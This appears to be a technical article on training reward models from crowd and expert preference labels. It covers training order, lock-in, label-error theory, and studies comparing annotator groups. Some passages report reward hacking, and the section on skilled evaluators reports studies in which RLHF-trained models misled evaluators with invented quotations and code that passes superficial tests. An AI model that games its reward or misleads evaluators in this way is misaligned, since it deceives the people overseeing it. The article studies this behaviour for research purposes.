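# Sequencing Crowd Labels and Expert Judgments When Training Reward Models

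## Reward models, crowd labels, expert labels and training in stages

A reward model scores an AI system's responses. Developers train it on human judgments of responses, then use its scores to train another model or to choose among that model's outputs. Some of the judgments come from paid or volunteer annotators without special knowledge, who work cheaply and in bulk. Doctors, programmers and other specialists give better judgments, but they are slower and much more expensive. Developers can train on the cheap judgments first and the expert ones afterwards, but the cheap judgments may teach the reward model mistakes that the few expert ones cannot correct.

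Suppose a patient with high blood pressure who takes ramipril asks a chatbot how to eat less salt. One answer, two sentences long, recommends cooking with less salt and avoiding salt substitutes because they contain potassium. The other fills a screen, with headings and a sample menu, and recommends replacing table salt with a potassium-based substitute. That advice is dangerous because ramipril, an ACE inhibitor, and the extra potassium together may push the patient's blood potassium too high. The NHS's *Common questions about ramipril* warns patients against substitutes such as Lo-Salt for this reason.

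A layperson who looks the advice up may become more convinced of it. The WHO's *Use of lower-sodium salt substitutes* (2025) suggests the same swap for adults in general. The wording, which Medical Brief reprints, excludes people whose condition might impair potassium excretion, but readers will see why this matters only if they know that ACE inhibitors slow that excretion. Even doctors can miss the connection. In *Severe hyperkalaemia due to the concomitant use of salt substitutes and ACE inhibitors*, Ray, Dorman and Watson (1999) described two such patients and thought that a less watchful doctor would have overlooked the salt substitute and wrongly stopped the drug.

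Suppose a crowd annotator prefers the longer of two responses and a pharmacist prefers the shorter. Each judgment yields a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the better one. The two labels contradict each other, and the reward model's training data may well contain thousands of crowd labels for every expert label.

### From a language model to one score

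Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model already trained on a great deal of text and changing its last step. A language model turns text into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and uses that list to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). In the standard design, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model takes the prompt and response together as input. A small linear layer then multiplies each number in the hidden state at the last token by a weight and adds up the products to get the score, r.

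Here, a feature is a property of a response that the model represents and can use in its score, such as length, politeness, or a conflict between the advice and the patient's medicine. The readout is the final linear layer, which computes the score as a weighted sum of the features. Training normally adjusts both the readout and the underlying language model, so the labels affect which features the model represents and how much weight each one gets.

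Annotators supply comparisons and the model has to produce scores. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the two. It assigns every item a positive strength and sets the chance that a beats b at a's share of their combined strength. With each strength written as e raised to the power of the score, this becomes

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Only the gap between the scores matters; adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Training then minimises the average, over all pairs, of the loss

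loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives the long answer 2.0 and the short one 1.0. The gap of 1.0 means the predicted chance that the long answer wins is σ(1) = 0.73. The annotator's label, which favours the long answer, produces a loss of 0.31, and the pharmacist's produces a loss of 1.31. The slope of the loss determines how strongly a label changes the gap. It equals the probability the model gave to the opposite verdict, which is 0.27 for the annotator's label and 0.73 for the pharmacist's.

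If thousands of similar crowd labels widen the gap to 4, the pharmacist's label produces a loss of 4.02 and a gradient of magnitude 0.98 with respect to the gap. Labels that contradict an old error produce the largest gradients, so the loss function does not protect the error. But the magnitude of this gradient cannot exceed 1 for any label, and each update changes the weights only slightly. Developers also tend to go through the data only once to avoid overfitting, as Lambert notes, so a scarce expert pair usually contributes to a single update.

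### Why optimisation enlarges an error

For mathematics and much of coding, developers now mostly use a program to check the answer and assign the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a model in training can find flaws in a learned reward. Reward models are still used for open-ended work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) gives clinical counselling and creative writing as examples of tasks where a program can't verify quality and written rules can't fully define it.

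In reinforcement learning, the policy (the model being trained) generates several responses to the same prompt, and the reward model scores each one. A common method, group relative policy optimization, subtracts the group's average from every score. Suppose four answers to the salt question score 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. The average is 1.0, so only the top answer, which recommends potassium, gets a positive value. The update makes that answer more likely and the two lowest less likely. Best-of-n sampling uses the same scores but doesn't change the policy. It draws n responses and outputs the one with the highest score, which in this example is also the potassium answer.

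Both procedures favour responses with high scores, and a response can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) analyse the simplest case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where the score equals true quality plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. On average, the amount by which a response's score exceeds the mean then splits between quality and noise in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, a response that scores 2 points above average is expected to be 1 point better than average.

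In that simple case the selected response is still an improvement. An error tied to a feature can do more damage, because the policy can learn to produce that feature. If annotators overrate length, for example, the policy can make every answer long. A counselling model that Baldo and colleagues trained against a reward model came to open more than half its replies with "Okay", which is harmless in a single reply. The preferences behind that reward model came from clinical psychologists, so expert labels do not by themselves prevent the problem.

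Developers therefore use a penalty or a fixed budget to limit the statistical distance between the policy and its starting point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that this budget should depend on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Developers can also shorten the policy's exposure to the reward model, which is why *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, puts its reward-model stage last.

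### Crowd, expert and cheap labels

A crowd label is a judgment by a paid or volunteer annotator without special knowledge of the subject. An expert label is a judgment by someone with tested or credentialed knowledge of the subject. Both definitions depend on the subject, so a cardiologist comparing two database queries gives a crowd label.

Projects draw the line in different places. For the dataset that Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators of science questions needed a relevant degree and annotators of code needed work experience as software engineers. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) sets the bar higher, with tenured scholars or journalists who have covered one beat for decades. Its raters label a gold set, meaning expert-labelled examples that serve as the reference for measuring a model. (A gold set for a reward model has to stay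 out of its training data.) When raters disagree, a senior expert settles the item, and disagreements that persist go to a larger group. Some such procedure is necessary, because experts differ among themselves as well as from the crowd, as Jha (2026) documents in *Whose Gold?*

A "cheap label" is any low-cost, less reliable label, such as a crowd label, a forum vote, or a label from a weaker model. Findings about one kind may not hold for the others.

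Forum votes are hard to classify as either crowd or expert labels. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, turned votes into preference pairs by drawing two replies to the same post and marking the one with more net upvotes as preferred. Their main source was StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites that includes a mathematics board, where many of the voters may be mathematicians. Such labels are cheap to collect, but they don't necessarily contain a layperson's errors.

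Researchers sometimes use a weaker model's labels as a substitute for a crowd's because a model can label any number of pairs. Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers entirely with a large reward model, since collecting as many human comparisons as they needed would have been too expensive. But models make their own mistakes. As an annotator, GPT-4 tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to write like it, a bias that crowd workers have no reason to share. We can learn about crowds from an experiment with a weak model's labels only to the extent that the model and the crowd make mistakes on the same responses.

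### Random and systematic error

Random errors are label mistakes unrelated to the content of the responses. If careful judges would choose response a over response b in 90% of comparisons, the best-fitting gap in scores is 2.2. If annotators then hit the wrong button at random one time in ten, response a wins 82% of the recorded labels and the best-fitting gap shrinks to 1.5, but a still ranks above b. Random error increases the number of labels a developer needs, but it averages out with enough labels.

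Systematic errors recur across similar questions. If annotators who cannot judge the medicine go by length, they will pick the longer answer to the salt question and to others like it. Collecting more of their labels increases the reward model's confidence in the wrong ranking. Having five laypeople vote on each pair would correct a misclick but still rank the potassium advice first. Besides length, Lambert lists flattery of the user, formatting habits and the outsized influence of a response's opening words among the known biases in preference data. Experts can have these biases too.

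Careless clicking produces random errors only if the carelessness is unrelated to the responses. A tired annotator who skims long answers makes mistakes that correlate with length, and those mistakes will not average out.

### Four orders of training

Staged training means training on one source of labels first and then on another, starting from the weights that the first stage produced. The usual order is cheap labels, then expert labels. A first stage on a very large number of cheap pairs is called preference pretraining. The WorldPM project used about 15 million forum pairs for this stage, followed by human-annotated sets of 7,000 to 800,000. Those annotators were not necessarily experts, so WorldPM's approach is similar to the crowd-then-expert plan but not the same. The hope is that bulk labels teach general qualities, such as whether a response is relevant and coherent, so that the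 scarce expert labels can be used for what the crowd gets wrong. This order also means that the final updates to the weights come from the better judgments.

Training on expert labels first and cheap ones second gives up that advantage. This order could still help, because the model might learn the right features early and the cheap labels would then extend its coverage to topics that no expert had time for. But a long final run of layperson labels could easily erode what the model learned from the pharmacist. The order looks more sensible if developers use the expert-trained model to filter the cheap labels before training on them.

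Mixed training uses both sources together. This is harmless when each source labels different kinds of tasks, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, where Wang and colleagues gave general tasks to one pool of annotators and science, code and foreign-language tasks to specialist pools. When the sources disagree about the same kind of comparison, the source with more labels determines the ranking. If nine crowd labels favour the long answer for every expert label that favours the short one, and the reward model cannot tell the sources apart, the loss is lowest when the long answer scores 2.2 points higher. Counting each expert label nine times makes the scores equal, and reversing the ranking takes a heavier weight still. A final stage of training on expert labels alone, by contrast, pushes the model towards the short answer from the start of that stage.

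Alternating rounds of crowd and expert labels fit the way developers buy data. Vendors deliver preference pairs in weekly batches, according to Lambert, and Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 rounds. Between rounds, developers retrain the model and have it write new responses to label, so they can alternate crowd and expert rounds and have experts review whatever the last crowd round seems to have got wrong. Experiments with this method are hard to interpret, though, because the responses change along with the labels, and a gain over single-pass training may come more from the newer responses than from the alternation.

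### Three forms of lock-in

Lock-in is an effect of early training that the available later expert data does not remove. The definition specifies available data because unlimited expert labels could presumably correct almost anything. The claim that training on crowd labels before expert labels causes lock-in can take three forms, each of which can be tested differently. In the salt example, the feature that the reward model needs is the conflict between the advice and the patient's medicine.

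(a) *The needed feature is lost or never formed.* Crowd labels that reward length don't train the model to track drug interactions, and retraining the underlying language model may overwrite what it had already learned about them. To test this, researchers can freeze the model after the crowd stage and fit a probe, a simple linear classifier, to separate advice with a harmful drug interaction from safe advice using only the hidden states. If the probe does as well on unseen examples as it does with the original language model, nothing was lost. If it fails with both, the original model never had the feature, so the crowd labels did not cause its absence. They could still prevent the feature from forming later, but a probe that succeeds after the expert stage would rule that out.

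(b) *The feature is there but the readout doesn't use it.* In this case, the probe detects the feature, but the score doesn't reflect it. The test compares two versions of one answer, equal in length and style, that differ only in the salt advice. If, after the expert stage, the dangerous version scores lower by about as much as it does in a reward model trained on expert labels alone, the claim is refuted. If the score barely changes between versions, the claim stands, and refitting only the readout on the expert pairs would be a natural repair to try.

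(c) *Correction is possible but takes more expert labels than starting fresh.* Testing this requires two reward models built from the same language model, one trained on crowd labels and then expert labels, the other on expert labels only. Researchers add expert labels gradually and track both models' accuracy on a gold set. If the staged model reaches the target accuracy with no more expert labels than the fresh one, the claim is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that the fresh model needs 2,000 expert labels. If the staged model needs 5,000, crowd training has added 3,000 to the requirement; if it needs 800, crowd training has saved 1,200. The gold set should consist largely of pairs that laypeople tend to get wrong, because an average over easy pairs could hide the effect. Both models also need equally careful tuning, because too small a learning rate in the expert stage would look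 just like lock-in. The two accuracy curves may also cross, with the staged model ahead after 500 expert labels and behind after 5,000. The answer would then depend on how many expert labels the developer can obtain.

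## How much crowd and expert judgments differ

Few public datasets let readers compare crowd and expert labels, because most discard the record of who labelled what. MultiPref, which keeps that record, contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six language models, mostly to open-ended requests from real users. Two crowd annotators and two screened experts labelled every pair on the same five-point scale. In August 2026, Jha used these labels to measure how often the two groups disagree.

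Each group had two annotators, so a disagreement within a group left no majority. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, so any rule for settling splits would have decided about half of the expert verdicts. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowd annotators agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowd label differed from the expert label on 23.6% of those pairs. Usually one group called a tie and the other picked a winner, but on 9.2% of the pairs the groups picked opposite winners.

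Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum because pairs on which both groups are unanimous are probably easier than the rest. Over all 10,461 pairs, the figure ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how split votes are counted. The 2.5% comes from counting every split as a tie, which makes a reversal impossible wherever either group was divided, so it doesn't contradict the minimum. It is less clear that difficulty matters much, because the groups differed about as often when the two competing models were far apart in quality as when they were closely matched.

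Random error alone could produce a figure like 9.2%. If we ignore ties and assume that every annotator, crowd or expert, has an independent 18% chance of picking the worse response, two annotators agree on the right answer 67% of the time and on the wrong one 3% of the time. Among pairs where both groups are unanimous, they would then contradict each other about 9% of the time, even though neither group knows anything the other doesn't. Comparing two crowd groups with each other would be a useful control, but MultiPref has too few crowd annotators per pair for that. There is a hint in Jha's other dataset, MT-Bench, where two groups that were not crowds, the benchmark's own authors and recruited experts, reversed each other on 8.5% of 246 comparable items.

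### Errors that cancel in a ranking

Jha also ranked the six models by win rate, once with crowd labels and once with expert labels, and got the same order both times. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, so reversals that take wins away from it tend to be offset by others that add wins. Changing the annotators moved no model's win rate by more than 2.8 percentage points. The matching order was partly luck, since two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping. With ten models spread over the same range, the probability that at least one would change places is 0.86.

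A reward model may not benefit from this cancelling, because it learns from each pair separately. Suppose the crowd favoured the longer answer in all 265 or so reversed pairs. If the six models write long answers equally often, their ranking doesn't change, but every one of those crowd labels pushes the reward model towards favouring longer answers. If the reversals follow no pattern, they average out in the reward model too. The published numbers are compatible with either case, and Jha did not sort the reversed pairs by length or subject. Jha conjectures that reward models inherit the disagreement, but did not train any to test this.

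### Disagreement about taste

Many disagreements involve no mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, another set of about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. After setting aside ties and slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about the winner on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while invented facts and other errors contributed to only 14% and 24%. Other causes were formatting, ambiguous prompts, and whether and how a model should refuse.

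When two responses differ only in style, an expert label can't correct a crowd label. A pharmacist's preference for short answers is a matter of taste, not pharmacology. A developer who replaces crowd labels with expert labels across a whole dataset therefore pays partly for knowledge and partly for a different group's preferences about things like headings.

Reward models do poorly on pairs that divide annotators. In a Bradley–Terry model, the two responses in an evenly divided pair should get nearly equal scores, if the model can predict the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that the usual training does not achieve this, even with every annotator's label instead of the majority's. One of their reward models, trained by regression on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings, separated the two responses by 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and by 1.22 when they were divided. A policy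 trained on those scores would learn one side's preference almost as strongly as one that annotators share. Training the model to predict a distribution of scores for each response, instead of a single score, made it noticeably better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones.

Dropping the contested pairs is a cruder remedy, and it may discard useful data. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 summary comparisons. The set with the lowest agreement produced the least accurate model, but a set spanning the full range of agreement did better than the set with the highest. Their explanation is that people agree most readily when one summary is obviously bad, and a model learns little from such pairs.

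The format of a question also affects the answer. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 computer science students judge the same responses twice, once by rating each response alone and once by comparing two. A student's ratings and comparisons agreed only 60% of the time. Researchers who question crowds and experts in different formats may therefore mistake an effect of the format for a difference in knowledge.

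### When several crowd labels match one expert

The claim that a few cheap annotators can replace an expert goes back to Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to redo five language-labelling jobs that experts had already done. They collected ten labels per item, 21,690 in all, for $25.82.

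One of the jobs was to rate the emotions in news headlines. A single worker agreed with the experts less well than another expert did, but the averaged ratings of several workers, four on average, agreed as well as an expert's. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten workers fell just short of one expert.

The other four jobs gave similar results, though not all of them had an expert figure to compare with:

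- On the similarity of word pairs, ten workers' average correlated at 0.952 with the reference scores, against 0.958 in an earlier study.
- On whether one sentence follows from another, a vote of ten reached 89.7% accuracy. Experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of such items.
- On which of two events in a text came first, ten workers reached 94%. Nobody had measured experts on this simplified version.
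- On which sense of "president" a passage used, workers disagreed with the expert label once in 177 cases, by nine votes to one, and the expert label turned out to be wrong.

Snow and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected non-experts to find them natural and easy to learn. Any fluent reader has the information needed to judge whether a headline is sad, so the workers' errors were mostly scattered, and averaging removes such errors. None of the tasks involved a long answer whose main fault the labeller couldn't see.

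### When more votes make things worse

Voting helps only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), laypeople answered factual questions with help from a language model. When the model was wrong and gave neither explanation nor sources, 78.2% of them agreed with it and 21.8% got the question right. They agreed with correct answers less often, at 67.2%. If five independent people each have a 21.8% chance of being right, their majority is right about 7% of the time. The experimenters chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary questions, but a developer would consider hiring an expert for hard questions like these.

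The most careful recent comparisons come from research on emotional support. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts and a varying number of crowdworkers rate 200 conversations in which one person tries to comfort another. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Across 21 rating questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts but 0.33 between the crowd and the experts.

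The crowd mostly erred by rating too high, giving higher ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one of the four sets of conversations, the experts marked some replies as dismissive, and in 48% of those conversations at least one crowdworker read the same reply as validating or understanding. Neither averaging the crowd's ratings nor giving one group of crowdworkers an hour of training closed the gap.

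In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied what they call endorsement, an easily missed fault in which a chatbot comforts someone and, in the same warm tone, accepts their account of who is to blame. Two clinically trained raters and 94 laypeople looked for it in replies to distressed Reddit posts, with about three laypeople per reply. The lay majority found 18 of the 30 instances that both trained raters had confirmed. This is 60%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

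These laypeople were told to look for endorsement, but annotators who simply choose the better response are not. In the same experiment, the chatbot endorsed more when the researchers told it to act as a friend than when they told it to act as a therapist. Laypeople still gave the two versions almost the same overall ratings for helpfulness, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. Preference labels from these people would teach a reward model very little about endorsement, even if a developer bought many of them.

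Experts and crowds can prefer opposite things in fiction. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers to compare pairs of short passages in the style of famous authors, one by a trained writer and one by a prompted language model. On writing quality, the trained readers picked the AI passage about a quarter of the time. They were especially likely to reject text that a detector recognised as AI-written, partly because of its clichés. General readers picked the AI passage in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model.

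Any two general readers agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.08, against 0.41 for the trained readers). A reward model trained on thousands of their labels would still learn their lean towards AI text, even though a few of those labels might look like noise to a developer. The trained readers aren't a neutral standard either, since they had written the human passages, though nobody judged their own. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works, the conflict disappeared, and both groups preferred the AI passages for quality, at 58% and 70%. The gap between crowds and experts therefore depends on the responses they compare, and a gap measured on one model's output may not hold for its successor.

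### Skilled evaluators with too little time

Evaluators need time to apply their knowledge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with reasonably qualified people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Thirty-five experienced readers, including teachers and editors, had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long story. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The evaluators judged each model before and after reinforcement learning on a reward meant to imitate human approval.

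After the models were trained, evaluators approved more of their outputs, an increase of 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setting, but the share of correct outputs hardly changed. On the story questions, with a reward model built for that task, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented quotations. In programming, they wrote harder-to-read code that passed the few simple tests an evaluator was likely to try.

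Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that standard training caused this. They found that the code cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482, so the model usually could not have known the answer and could do little except guess and argue well. The reward model didn't receive the story at all.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports a rerun of one setting with the full story, a newer model and a step of written reasoning before the answer. In that rerun, accuracy rose along with the reward. Truncating the input again while keeping the newer model lowered accuracy sharply but did not reproduce the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy, so the older model or the missing reasoning step probably contributed as well. The rerun did not include human evaluators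 or the programming task, where truncation affected about 30% of the problems. Wen and colleagues reply that truncation is common in practice, and that withholding the story imitates evaluators who have no time to check a long text.

The critique doesn't apply to the measurements of people. Capable readers who had three minutes accepted most of the wrong answers from a model that had learned to argue for its wrong answers. It is still unclear how often ordinary training produces such a model. But an expert who labels as quickly as crowd workers may well make the same mistakes they do, so a developer who buys expert labels is partly paying for the time experts spend on them.

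### Experts who disagree, and experts who don't check

Jha's figure of 50.1% for experts who contradict each other comes from general requests, where taste matters a lot. Experts also disagreed in psychiatry, where the stakes are high. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists used a shared rubric with eight criteria to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

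Some psychiatrists scored consistently lower than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and another about cultural context. A developer who averages such ratings gets a compromise that none of the three would defend. Hiring only one of them would train the reward model on that psychiatrist's approach as though the whole profession shared it.

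Discussion reduces disagreement in some fields. Gooding and Mansoor recount an earlier project on summaries in which researchers initially agreed on 65% to 80% of comparisons, and on about 95% after discussing them. Much of the disagreement therefore arose because one person had noticed something another had missed. The psychiatrists' differences are more fundamental, so discussion would probably resolve fewer of them.

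Experts also take shortcuts. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes ten specialists who tested a system for answering questions about research papers. They were exacting about numbers and figures, but only one set out to check whether the citations were correct. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible. The WorldPM project found a similar sensitivity to style in test sets labelled by crowds.

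Experts may be poor guides to what users like. In one dataset used by Kumar and colleagues, the people who had asked for support rated the replies themselves. The crowd agreed with those ratings more than the experts did on six of nine questions, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd and the support-seekers may have agreed only because both rated generously. Even so, a developer who wants a chatbot that people find comforting has some reason to prefer the crowd's labels, though concern about endorsement would be a reason not to.

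### Which side AI judges take

Researchers often replace crowd labels with a language model's, so it matters whose judgments these models resemble. Jha collected overall preferences from three open-weight models on MultiPref pairs. All three agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, but by small margins of 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two responses reversed the models' preferences on 24% to 45% of pairs. Jha suggests that the models may have learned a crowd's preferences from their training data, but could not test this.

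Other comparisons found the opposite. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the language model reached a median kappa of 0.60 with the experts, compared with 0.33 for the crowd. Chi and colleagues likewise found that two AI judges agreed with the clinically trained raters more closely than laypeople did. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowdworkers coded social science texts using the same written instructions as earlier human coders, but agreed with those coders less than language models did.

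In all three of these experiments, the models worked from specific questions or a written codebook, whereas Jha's models gave an overall preference. A model may apply an expert's criteria well when it is given them, and lean towards popular taste otherwise. This remains a guess, because *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* varied the instructions for one task but compared the original codebook with a revised one rather than with no codebook. If it is right, a language model that labels pairs without a rubric is a fair substitute for a crowd in some respects, but giving it a good rubric makes it a poor substitute because it then makes too few of the crowd's mistakes.

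### Where expert labels are worth their price

An expert label probably adds the most over a crowd label when only someone with special knowledge can see the fault and the faulty answer looks better to everyone else. The potassium advice is an example, and endorsement is too, to a lesser degree. Web searches and AI assistance, which the annotation guidelines for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) covered, could narrow the gap when the missing fact is easy to look up, but they will help less when a layperson doesn't know there is anything to look up.

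There is little direct evidence of how much crowd and expert judgments differ in medicine and code. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the same answers to patients' questions, but the physicians scored accuracy and potential harm while the laypeople scored clarity and trustworthiness. The ratings therefore don't show how often the two groups would have preferred different answers. In code, Wen and colleagues compared evaluators' judgments with test results but had no lay group. A large gap between crowd and expert judgments is plausible in both fields, but its size is unknown.

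Expert labels have little advantage over crowd labels when any careful reader can see what matters, as in most of the tasks from 2008, and several crowd labels can then replace one expert label for less money. The advantage can also shrink, and may disappear, when experts judge material outside their own subject. According to *Generics in science communication* (2026), psychologists and biomedical researchers interpreted the conclusions of scientific studies as applying less broadly than laypeople did, but experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople.

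Expert labels may have no advantage over crowd labels on length, format and tone, because those labels are meant to measure users' taste. In law, the better source depends on the question. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) draws on an experiment that asked laypeople and legal professionals the same questions about a contract with hidden fees. Laypeople thought the fees were unfair but the contract was enforceable. A reward model for legal advice should learn from lawyers whether a court would enforce such a contract, and from laypeople what an ordinary customer thought they were agreeing to.

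Most preference datasets mix all these kinds of pair. With a reversal rate of 9.2% over general requests, experts could add almost nothing on most requests and a great deal on a few, so MultiPref's average is a poor guide to what a pharmacist would add on questions about medicines.

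## What theory says about label errors and training order

Suppose crowd labels on some task are right 75% of the time and expert labels 95% of the time. A developer can't decide which labels to buy from accuracy alone, because accuracy doesn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones. For a reward model with fixed features and an adjustable readout, we can calculate how much this distinction matters and when the order of training affects the result. Real reward models also change their features during training, so only some of these results apply to them.

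### The cost of random error

Take a pair in which a careful judge would choose response a with probability p. If each label then flips with probability ε, the recorded label favours a with probability

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

With a flip rate of 25%, a change of 10 percentage points in p changes q by only 5 points. Fisher information is the standard measure of how much one label reveals about the gap in scores. It equals the squared sensitivity of q to the gap, divided by the label's variance, q(1 − q). When the two responses are almost equally good, p and q are both close to 1/2, so the variance is about 1/4 with or without flips. Flips multiply the sensitivity by 1 − 2ε, so they multiply the information by about (1 − 2ε)².

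A crowd label with 75% accuracy (ε = 0.25) carries 0.25 times as much information as a clean label, while an expert label with 95% accuracy (ε = 0.05) carries 0.81 times as much. One expert label is therefore worth 0.81 / 0.25 = 3.24 crowd labels. If a crowd label costs a tenth as much as an expert label, the price of one expert label buys ten crowd labels, which together carry as much information as 2.5 clean labels. Expert labels would be the better buy only if they cost less than about 3.2 times as much as crowd labels.

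*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives an error bound with the same factor for direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The bound is proportional to √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of labels. To keep the bound constant as the flip rate ε rises, n has to grow in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2ε)². The paper also changes the loss so that, on average, it equals the loss on clean labels. In the earlier example, where random misclicks shrank the best-fitting gap from 2.2 to 1.5, this correction would restore 2.2. To use it, the developer must know the flip rate or, in practice, tune it on held-out data.

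The exchange rate of 3.2 crowd labels per expert label applies only to close pairs. If a careful judge would choose response a 90% of the time, the same formula gives 5.7. At 99% it gives about 11, so an expert label that costs ten times as much as a crowd label is slightly cheaper for the same information. Close pairs are the best case for the less accurate annotator, since (1 − 2ε)² is the largest share of information that can survive a channel that flips bits at rate ε. *Application of information-percolation method to reconstruction problems on graphs* (2018) includes this result among its standard facts. Lopsided pairs matter less for this calculation, however, because even a clean label gives little information about the exact size of a large gap.

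The calculation also assumes that annotators flip easy and hard pairs at the same rate. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) instead simulates annotators who differ in a sensitivity β and choose response a with probability σ(β × gap). An annotator with β = 1 is reliable, one with β = 0 guesses, and one with a negative β tends to choose the worse response. Annotators with β between 0 and 1 make most of their extra errors on close pairs. An annotator with β = 0.5 provides a quarter of a reliable annotator's information on a close pair, but about half on a pair where the reliable annotator would choose the better response 90% of the time, so the expert's advantage shrinks as pairs get easier. Jha found that crowds and experts differed about as often when the competing models were far apart as when they were closely matched, which is mild evidence for a constant flip rate.

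Average accuracy can also hide differences between workers. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) measures a crowd's quality by averaging (2 × accuracy − 1)² over its members. For one worker, this equals (1 − 2ε)². The number of labels a task needs is inversely proportional to the crowd's quality. Suppose half the workers are always right and the other half guess. Average accuracy is still 75%, but the quality is 0.5, twice that of a crowd in which everyone is right 75% of the time. To benefit, the developer has to find out who is guessing. Karger and colleagues do this by comparing workers' answers to the same questions. Their method assumes that errors are independent, so workers who share a misconception would look reliable because they agree with one another.

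Labeling a single pair reliably takes far more than 3.2 crowd labels. If each worker has an independent 75% chance of being right, a majority vote of seven is right 93% of the time, and reaching 95% takes nine votes. But a reward model learns from many pairs, so one label on each of nine comparable close pairs gives the equivalent of 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 clean labels, while nine votes on one pair produce a single label worth about 0.81 of a clean one. If errors are random, developers collecting training data should usually spread crowd labels over more pairs. Repeated votes make more sense in a test set, where each answer has to be right.

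### Where more crowd labels stop helping

Now suppose the crowd is still 75% accurate, but all annotators make the same mistakes, so they all choose the worse response on a quarter of the pairs. These shared errors don't average out. However many labels the developer bought, a reward model that learned the crowd's verdicts perfectly would rank those pairs wrongly. The (1 − 2ε)² calculation would still give 3.2 crowd labels per expert label, but no number of crowd labels could replace an expert label on those pairs.

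*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a general version of this. With unlimited data, training on the Bradley–Terry loss recovers the labellers' own choice probabilities if some set of scores can reproduce them. Otherwise it finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often in the data. For example, if a crowd prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, each 70% of the time, no scores can reproduce that cycle. When the three comparisons are equally common, the closest fit gives all three responses the same score.

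The guarantee covers only pairs of responses that the labellers compared. The reward model's predictions about other pairs depend on how it generalises, so a developer could have unlimited crowd labels for short answers and still know little about how the model will score long ones.

### Learning a correction to the crowd

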